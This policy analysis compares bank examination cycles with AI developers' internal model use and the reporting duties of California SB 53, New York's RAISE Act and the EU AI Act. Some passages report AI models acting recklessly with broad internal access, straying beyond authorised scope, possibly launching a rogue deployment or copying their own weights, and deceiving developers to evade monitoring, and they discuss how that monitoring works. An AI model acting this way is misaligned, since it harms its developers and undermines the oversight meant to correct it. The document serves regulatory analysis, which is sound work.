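Since 2025, the agencies have reduced the minimum amount of examination for smaller banks. In September 2026 they raised the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion, as a new housing law required. The OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) describes these banks as small and non-complex. *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that up to 188 more banks may qualify. That is about 4 percent of banks that file Call Reports.

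It was the third increase in a decade. The limit had earlier doubled from $500 million to $1 billion, which was expected to cover 611 more institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Finalize Extended Exam Cycle for Small Banks* (2016). ABA Banking Journal's *Final Rule Implements Extended Exam Cycle for More Banks* (2018) reported the next rise, to $3 billion. The agencies argued then that the longer cycle should not appreciably increase these banks' risk of getting into difficulty.

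Studies of how quickly examination findings go stale give that argument some support. At sound banks, the findings keep some value for at least about six quarters, or eighteen months. But that is the low end of the range, and Hirtle and Lopez found it when the industry was under strain. A good rating is also an imperfect sign that a bank is sound, since many banks that failed still had one a few years earlier. Even so, the change is modest compared with the 1980s, when the FDIC allowed sound banks to go three years between examinations and some small ones five.

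The OCC has also cut back what examiners must do during each cycle. OCC's *Examinations* (2025) removed every examination activity at community banks that only OCC policy had required, effective 1 January 2026. The OCC defines community banks as those with up to $30 billion in assets. The law still requires a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, and examiners still review each bank's finances off-site every quarter and talk to its managers.

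One of the deleted requirements directly affects the action lag. Examiners previously had to follow up every quarter on open matters requiring attention, which are formal demands that a bank fix a problem, unless a senior official approved a different timetable. They also had to check each quarter on banks under enforcement orders. Now they do both when they consider it appropriate. This could free them to spend more time on urgent cases, but they no longer have a fixed deadline for checking whether a bank has acted.

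The Federal Reserve is also reducing its supervisory staff. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, announced a plan to cut the supervision and regulation division from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Most of the reduction was to come from retirements, voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies. In a 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren describes the cut as falling on the Federal Reserve Board's own division. Correia and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 2,300 examiners across the whole Federal Reserve, so the plan does not mean 30 percent of examiners will go. A smaller central staff could still take longer to review what examiners send and agree on a response.

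An August 2026 rule from the OCC and the FDIC narrows the findings that examiners can turn into formal demands (National Law Review, *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material Financial*, 2026). Under the rule, examiners can issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of law or for an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to the bank or pose a material risk to the insurance fund. They can record lesser weaknesses as observations, but the bank does not have to act on them.

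The rule counts damage to liquidity as harm, so an examiner who found a shortage of ready cash could probably still demand a remedy. It would be harder to use the rule against poor risk management at a profitable bank, because the examiner would have to explain what losses it could cause before any had occurred.

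## How AI models are used inside their developers before release

Bank supervisors know which banks they oversee, even when the figures they have are months old. AI authorities have no comparable list of models, because a developer's staff can use a new model for weeks before the company announces it. The length of that period depends partly on what counts as internal deployment.

### Competing definitions

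*AI Behind Closed Doors* defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", so it ends when the first outsider gets access. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure. Examples are machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems. They chose this definition to include models that do such work while the public is also using them.

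*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. It includes unreleased models, and released models if staff have a version with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

Suppose a developer releases a coding model in June and its engineers keep using it to write training software. Under the exclusive definition, internal deployment ends in June. Charnock and colleagues would still count the engineers' use as internal deployment, while Delaney and colleagues would count it only if the engineers' version or access differs from the public's.

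The exclusive definition is the right one for measuring how long a model stays hidden from outsiders. It is less useful for finding where a faulty model could do damage inside a company, since that doesn't depend on the release date. An authority that relied on this definition would also miss changes in how staff use a public model, such as starting to let it edit training code without review.

### From training checkpoint to release

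During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes several versions from this stage. One was a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which testers used to find out what the model could do when it did not refuse.

A small number of staff may then start using the model for real work. OpenAI did this with a model it had trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to design new tests. Developers may therefore discover some dangerous behaviour only after internal deployment has begun.

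Wider use inside the company comes next. Anthropic opened the first early version of Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February 2026. Most test results in the system card describe the final snapshot, so they don't exactly describe what staff were using in February.

Developers also give some models to outside testers. Anthropic sent Mythos Preview to several groups, including government organisations, which assessed its cyber abilities and the risk of losing control of it, among other things. This testing has usually happened shortly before launch. OpenAI has said it will also let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and gave no terms of access, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

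The last steps are announcement and release, which can be far apart. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, with no plan to make it generally available. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria.

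### Wider access and fewer safeguards

A developer's staff can often give a model access to the company's training systems, which a member of the public using it through a website can't do. Delaney and colleagues list what internal models may reach, including training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls, private code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model that misbehaved with this access could corrupt its successor's training data or copy its own weights out of the company.

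Some employees may also work with helpful-only versions, which lack the filters that normally make a model refuse. An employee who wanted help with a cyberattack would therefore face fewer obstacles than a customer.

A model's good behaviour can lead staff to supervise it less. The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes Anthropic's account of this happening with Mythos Preview. The model seemed so reliable that staff used it widely, often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than earlier models had. On rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Its failures may have been rarer than those of earlier models, but each could do more damage because staff had given it more access.

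Monitoring can limit the damage. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under the new system, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

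If this works as intended, OpenAI would know about some serious problems within about an hour of detecting them. Nearly all of the delay before a supervisor learned about those problems would then be the time OpenAI took to report them.

### How long models have stayed internal

Developers rarely publish both the date staff began using a model and the date outsiders learned of it. Delaney and colleagues give figures for the first three models below, and the dates for Astra come from OpenAI.

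| Model | Published period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months | Internal use and safety testing before the public launch |
| GPT-5 | Three weeks | METR's access before the launch; internal use may have begun earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April 2026 | From the opening of an early version to staff until the announcement |
| Astra | About four weeks, from 7 August to early September 2026 | From OpenAI's finding that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks until its general availability |

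Delaney and colleagues write that the internal-only period has become shorter since GPT-4, but the evidence is thin. They acknowledge in a note that the GPT-5 figure covers only one outside evaluator's access. That leaves GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, two models from different companies. The 42 days for Mythos Preview are also a minimum, because a small group at Anthropic may have used the model before the company opened it more widely.

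On 18 August OpenAI still described Astra as an upcoming model, and it did not say when internal use had begun. But the date of its finding shows that OpenAI had evidence of a serious danger about four weeks before most customers could use the model. The finding concerned the "Critical" level, the higher of two in OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans a release.

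Other models have no known release date. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported concern inside both companies about their unreleased models, based on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame, some of these models may never reach the public, although neither company has decided to withhold its whole next generation of models.

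### How far ahead the internal models are

How long a model has been in internal use doesn't show how much more it can do than the models already on sale. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR directly assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access. The assessment covers February and March 2026.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting existing software or finding security flaws. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR concluded that they could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

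These results describe what the internal models could do but don't measure how far ahead of public models they were. The other evidence on the size of that lead is indirect.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, and that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, so anyone who judged the company by its public models at that time would have underestimated what it had internally.

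Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote in a post that Astra had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). This is only a rough estimate of the advantage from Astra, because it comes from one manager's comment about product plans, made just after the model went on sale.

By November, the companies' unreleased models were far more capable than their public ones, according to an Axios report by Mills relayed in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. One example is a research version of Claude that helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Exame adds that two communities of specialists in computer-checked mathematics said they had verified the proof. This is strong evidence of what an internal model can contribute, but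 measuring the gap between internal and public models would require giving public models the same problem and the same expert help.

Several pressures could widen the gap. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since rivals could use them too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that a company that automates its researchers' work could extend its lead with each new model, so it would gain more by keeping its best models to itself. Safety concerns can also lead companies to withhold models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities, while its staff continued to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since discussed keeping their most capable models for internal use or for narrow purposes such as mathematics, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

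Developers have a financial reason to release a model rather than keep it internal, since a model that nobody outside the company can use earns nothing directly. Some employees told Axios they feared that managers would put commercial interests first. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November.

Safety measures can also slow development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks in the summer, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic delayed part of the training of a recent model to strengthen security. If a company slows training as much as release, the gap need not widen. But when the conditions for public release are stricter than those for internal use, as they were for Mythos Preview, the gap will probably widen.

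### How often developers test their own models

A supervisor can't learn of a model's new ability until the developer has measured it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares developers' safety frameworks, which set out when developers will test for dangerous abilities. The versions in force in December 2025 differed widely.

| Framework | When the company would test |
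|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | In full after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI, version 2 | For every frontier model meant for outside release; for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | For a full risk assessment, at the first external deployment and again after major gains; capability tests may follow a training run |
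| Microsoft | During and after initial training, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. When increases in effective compute trigger testing, a model that improves quickly is tested sooner than it would be at fixed calendar intervals. OpenAI's framework explicitly covered some internal agents, while Google DeepMind's scheduled its full risk assessments around external deployment.

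Anthropic originally gave itself three months between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that one round finished three days late, and that the extra time let staff draw out the model's abilities more thoroughly. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. If a new ability is equally likely to appear on any day between tests, the change lengthens the average wait for a test from about six weeks to three months.

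Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The report must cover all publicly deployed models, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic itself decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos Preview. The latest Risk Report discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview 42 days later, when it announced the model. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. A May revision changed how it updates its risk assessments of individual models between regular reports, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July.

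Early signs in training had suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intended) before opening it to staff. The company wanted to make sure that the model would not damage internal systems.

A one-day review is too short for the slower tests. Some of Anthropic's work on biological risks took so long that experts had to use an earlier snapshot of the model, although automated tests suggested that the snapshot's relevant abilities were comparable to the final model's. Anthropic also acknowledges that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. The review was still better than giving staff access without one, but staff were using the model widely before most of the evidence had been gathered.

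### Faster research during the unseen period

Staff who use an internal model to write training code or run experiments may finish its successor sooner. If their work doubled the pace of AI progress, the 42 days before the Mythos Preview announcement would contain as much progress as 84 days at the old pace, and a six-month gap between tests would contain a year's worth.

It is uncertain how much internal use speeds up AI progress. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. This doesn't mean AI models improved four times as fast, because faster staff work doesn't shorten training runs. In an invented project with 10 days of staff work and 20 days of waiting for training runs, staff working four times as fast would finish their part in 2.5 days. The whole project would take 22.5 days instead of 30, which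 is about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy. Its threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, compared with 2018–2024, and a doubling of researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold. The model had improved by more than the previous trend predicted, but the company attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research. This was Anthropic's own judgment, and it concerns both how the company built Mythos Preview and what staff could do with the model afterwards.

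OpenAI's figures show that its researchers had come to rely heavily on AI by mid-August 2026. Liberty reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. More experiments should help research, but these figures measure effort, and many of the extra experiments may have taught the researchers little.

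METR's findings also suggest that the effect is uneven. Agents that complete weeks of well-defined engineering can speed up much of a developer's work, but their strategic judgment is weaker, so people still have to decide which research is worth doing. The pauses at OpenAI show that the risks of internal use can also slow research.

A large speed-up during the unseen period is therefore still unproven. Even a moderate speed-up would make fixed reporting dates less useful, because more would change between reports. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers also write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

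## What AI developers must tell authorities, and when

Under the rules in California, New York and the EU, routine reports are due when a developer releases a model, when training passes a set amount of computing power, or when three months have passed. None of the rules expressly requires a routine report on the day a developer's staff start using a new model. Depending on the model, an authority may learn of it during training, on launch day or never.

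### Which developers have to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model, intending to use that much computing power on it. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large frontier developers have to send regular reports on internal use.

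New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no explicit limit of that kind, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, so its rules cover more models.

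Both state laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer could therefore find many smaller faults in an internal model without having to mention them in a risk report.

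### Reports tied to release

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report contains mostly product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement. RAISE has the same requirement.

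The developer posts the report on its own website, so state officials can read it no earlier than anyone else and have no set period to object before launch. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes use by the developer's own staff and access given to outsiders mainly to evaluate the model or help develop it. Anthropic therefore did not have to publish a transparency report when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to staff or outside testers. It probably did have to publish one when it offered the model to cybersecurity partners in April, even though the public could not use it. Anthropic published the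 system card only then, 42 days after staff gained access, which was consistent with the law.

If a developer never releases a model, its transparency report never falls due. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A supervisor would want to know about such a result, especially if staff could still use the model, but OpenAI would have had to include it in the transparency report only if it had released the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the report for that model has to summarise its own risk assessments, not those of its unreleased predecessor.

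This makes some sense, because a transparency report mainly informs customers and the public, who face less risk from a model they can't use. But a model that a developer holds back as unsafe can still do harm inside the company, and the authorities learn nothing about it from a report tied to release.

The EU's equivalent, set out in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is more detailed. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. When a signatory places a model with systemic risk on the market, it must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The report contains detailed test results and describes the model's capabilities. Delaney and colleagues note that it must also cover security measures and how the developer has used the model,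 including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office can therefore learn how a released model was used inside the company only after that use has taken place.

Kwon and Casper find that when a model stays internal, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how the company manages risk. The framework does not have to cover what any particular internal model can do.

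### Notice during training

The EU's notification duty can start much earlier. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 threshold or the provider learns that it will. According to the Act's recitals, developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

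Suppose a developer plans a 100-day training run that will use 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate. The run passes the 10^25 threshold on day 5. A developer that had not foreseen this would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, by day 19, with 81 days of training left. Because this developer planned the run, its two weeks start when it knows the run will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins.

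The notice comes early but contains little information. The provider must show that the model meets the threshold, at a stage when nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The provider need not say when staff will start using it. An updated version may not require a new notice, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model.

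It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model the developer never intends to sell. For general-purpose models, the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that plans a launch can't safely delay the notice on these grounds, but one that plans to keep the model to itself could argue that it doesn't have to give notice.

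Kwon and Casper set out the case against that argument. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use", which arguably describes what a company does when it gives staff a working model connected to its code and tools. That phrase applies to AI systems, however, and for general-purpose models the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal deployment usually involves building such a system, so they conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use.

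The same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, according to the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This supports covering frontier models, but a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and cannot create a duty by itself.

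Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Kwon and Casper read this exemption as ending when internal deployment begins, because the company has then put the system into service. But staff may test a model and rely on it in the same week, so a developer could say that the model is still in development for as long as staff keep improving it. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial products.

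If Kwon and Casper are right that the Act treats most internal models as placed on the market, developers would presumably have to submit the full Model Report for those models too. This seems to conflict with their finding that the AI Office receives only the general framework for internal systems. The broad reading would close much of the EU's reporting gap, but in January 2026 Kwon and Casper described its key boundaries as untested. A developer that disagreed with this reading would have little reason to send the report unless asked.

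### Summaries every three months

The closest equivalent to the Call Report in AI law is SB 53's required summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models. Large frontier developers must send it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they specify in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries.

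The developer can choose a different reporting schedule itself. It could tell Cal OES that it would report every six months without needing the office's approval, though it would have to be able to defend that schedule as reasonable. SB 53 also sets no filing delay, so it does not limit how old the assessments in a summary can be.

New York's rule is stricter on both points. Developers can use a different schedule only if the Department of Financial Services (DFS) agrees, as the law firm Davis Polk also notes. Under DFS guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Most banks have the same 30 days to file their Call Reports. DFS also supervises New York's state-chartered banks, so it already has experience supervising through quarterly reports.

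An assessment that a developer finishes on 1 January 2027 could therefore take until 30 April, or 119 days, to reach DFS, while one finished on 31 March could take 30 days. If New York's timetable had applied a year earlier, Anthropic's summary for the first quarter of 2026 would have been due on 30 April, 65 days after staff received Mythos Preview and 23 days after the public announcement. Officials can therefore learn about a model with a short internal-only period sooner from its system card than from the confidential summary, which matters most for models that stay internal for longer.

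Both laws require a summary of "any" assessment, but neither sets a minimum number of assessments. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and it can be fined for not following that framework. If the framework calls for an assessment every six months, the developer might therefore have nothing new to report every other quarter.

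A bank has to fill in the same form as its competitors every quarter. By contrast, neither state law lists what an AI developer's internal-use summary must include, although both list what a transparency report must include. The statutes therefore do not expressly require a developer to name its internal models, give the dates on which staff gained access, or say what those models can access. Kwon and Casper add that a developer can leave out the underlying test results, the methods, and the raw logs of incidents.

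A template by Delaney and colleagues shows how much more a report could contain. It covers means, motive and opportunity, both for a model that misbehaves on its own and for an employee who misuses one. The model's means include its skill at AI research and software engineering. Evidence of motive would come from tests that give the model a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved, and from a log of actual misconduct. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well the company monitors it. For employees, the template covers security vetting, past violations and how many people have each level of access.

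These details affect how far an official can trust a conclusion. A developer might write that sabotage by its internal model is unlikely because staff monitor the model. To judge that claim, the official would need to know what share of the model's actions staff monitor and how often they catch deliberate sabotage in tests. The template goes beyond the legal minimum, and a developer can comply with either state law without giving such figures.

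The summaries are exempt from both states' public records laws, so outside researchers can't compare them either. New York may share them with other government bodies. It is less clear that Cal OES may do the same, because SB 53's clause on sharing mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

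### Three gaps compared with the statutes

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three categories: unclear scope, assessments at fixed points in time, and regulators' dependence on what developers tell them.

Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope in the state laws is the undefined word "extensively". A developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". A company could open a model to 50 engineers, then 500, then its whole staff, and say at each step that use was not yet extensive. The ambiguity weakens the review before internal deployment, but it affects the quarterly summaries less than Kwon and Casper imply, because the duty to submit them covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, extensive or not.

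Fixed assessments are a more serious problem. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then changes during February through daily fine-tuning and new tools. By March the model may have very different abilities, but the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. Both state laws let each developer define, in its framework, when a model is "substantially modified". Even if a change meets that definition, the developer must publish a new transparency report only if it then deploys the modified model.

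Small changes to a model can add up to a large one. If a developer ignores any change that raises a model's test score by less than 5 percent, ten successive increases of 4 percent would raise the score by 48 percent (1.04^10 is about 1.48) without any of them counting. Comparing the model with the version last assessed, rather than with the previous day's version, would catch this, but neither state law requires that comparison.

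The EU Code handles change better because its requirements can be triggered by changes to a model as well as by fixed dates. It calls for new evaluations when a model passes set thresholds in training compute, in the computing power it uses to answer, or in what it can access. The Code also requires developers to update the Model Report after a material change, such as access to additional tools, but only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their earlier safety argument has been "materially undermined". The developer makes that judgment, and outsiders usually don't know enough to dispute it.

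Regulators depend on developers for information partly because an authority may need to know a model's training compute and uses to establish that the law covers it, but may be unable to demand those facts until it has done so. Kwon and Casper give the example of a federal bill introduced in September 2025, which would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights. Officials would first have to know which company to ask, so a developer could run a powerful internal model in breach of the bill for years unless an employee spoke up.

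RAISE reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. DFS opened a portal for this in November 2026, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, so officials will know whom to ask, but the Act does not require it to list the company's models.

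### What authorities can ask for and check

An authority depends less on what routine reports contain if it can demand more information. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents and other information from a provider, and evaluate a model itself if that information is not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

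These powers work well with the compute notice. Once the Commission learns from a notice that a particular model exists, it could ask when staff will start using the model and what early tests have shown. Kwon and Casper object that a power to request information is of little use when officials don't know what to request. That is still true of a model that the developer has not reported because it believes the Act does not apply. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would have to learn about the model from someone else.

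In New York, DFS can narrow the gap without a new law. RAISE lets it adopt further reporting requirements and decide what information a disclosure statement must contain. If DFS required the statement to list frontier models in internal use, developers could have to report a new model within the quarter, because they must renew the statement after a material change. SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar general power, so California would probably need legislation to do the same.

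An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The audits would have tested whether a developer substantially complied with its own safety protocol. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, includes independent safety compliance audits.

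California relies more on employees. SB 53 protects staff who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the most likely to notice that a summary has left out an important finding. An engineer who only uses the model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. RAISE has no equivalent protection.

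Both state laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue, while the EU's 3 percent would be $600 million. The state fines alone are unlikely to deter a large company from withholding commercially important information, although a public lawsuit could cost it more.

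New York is still building up the staff it needs to use its powers under RAISE. In September 2026 Hochul named a deputy director for RAISE, the first full-time employee of the new DFS office that will administer the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Other DFS staff were already working on the law. In November the attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement, and Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' frameworks. The centre could give the state technical expertise it lacks, but RAISE does not require developers to let the centre test unreleased models.

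The table lists the routine channels. Incident reports, which have deadlines of their own, are separate.

| Channel | What starts the clock | What the developer provides | Recipient and deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE transparency report | Offering a new or substantially modified model to third parties | Product information; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | The public, by the time of deployment | No audit |
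| EU Model Report | Placing a model on the market | Detailed test results, uses and safeguards | AI Office, on market placement | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| EU compute notice | Meeting the 10^25 threshold, or knowing that the model will | Evidence about the threshold | Commission, within two weeks | Commission can request more and designate models it finds itself |
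| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment | Cal OES, with no fixed filing delay | No audit; protection for some whistleblowers |
| RAISE internal-use summary | End of each calendar quarter, or an agreed schedule | Summary of any assessment | DFS, within 30 days | No audit; DFS can add reporting duties |
| RAISE disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Company's identity, owners and contacts | DFS, beforehand; renewal every two years or after a material change | DFS can fine false statements |

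## How long notice of AI incidents took in 2026

A developer may have to report a serious incident within days instead of waiting for the next quarterly summary. But this deadline applies only if the incident meets a narrow legal definition, and the countdown starts only when the developer notices the incident.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives every frontier developer, large or small, 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by severity: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death,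 and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

All these reporting periods start when the developer learns of the incident, or of its model's part in it. Suppose a model breaks into a company's systems on 1 March and its developer finds out on 30 April. The report to Cal OES is due on 15 May, 75 days after the break-in. A bank, by contrast, must report a material event within 15 days of the event itself.

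SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no limit on how long they may take to identify one. The first report can be short, with the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report if it learns more. The reporting section of the California code, as CounselStack reproduces it, does not require the developer to notify a company whose systems its model entered, though other laws might.

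### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

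According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. A thief could therefore copy the weights of a frontier model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt.

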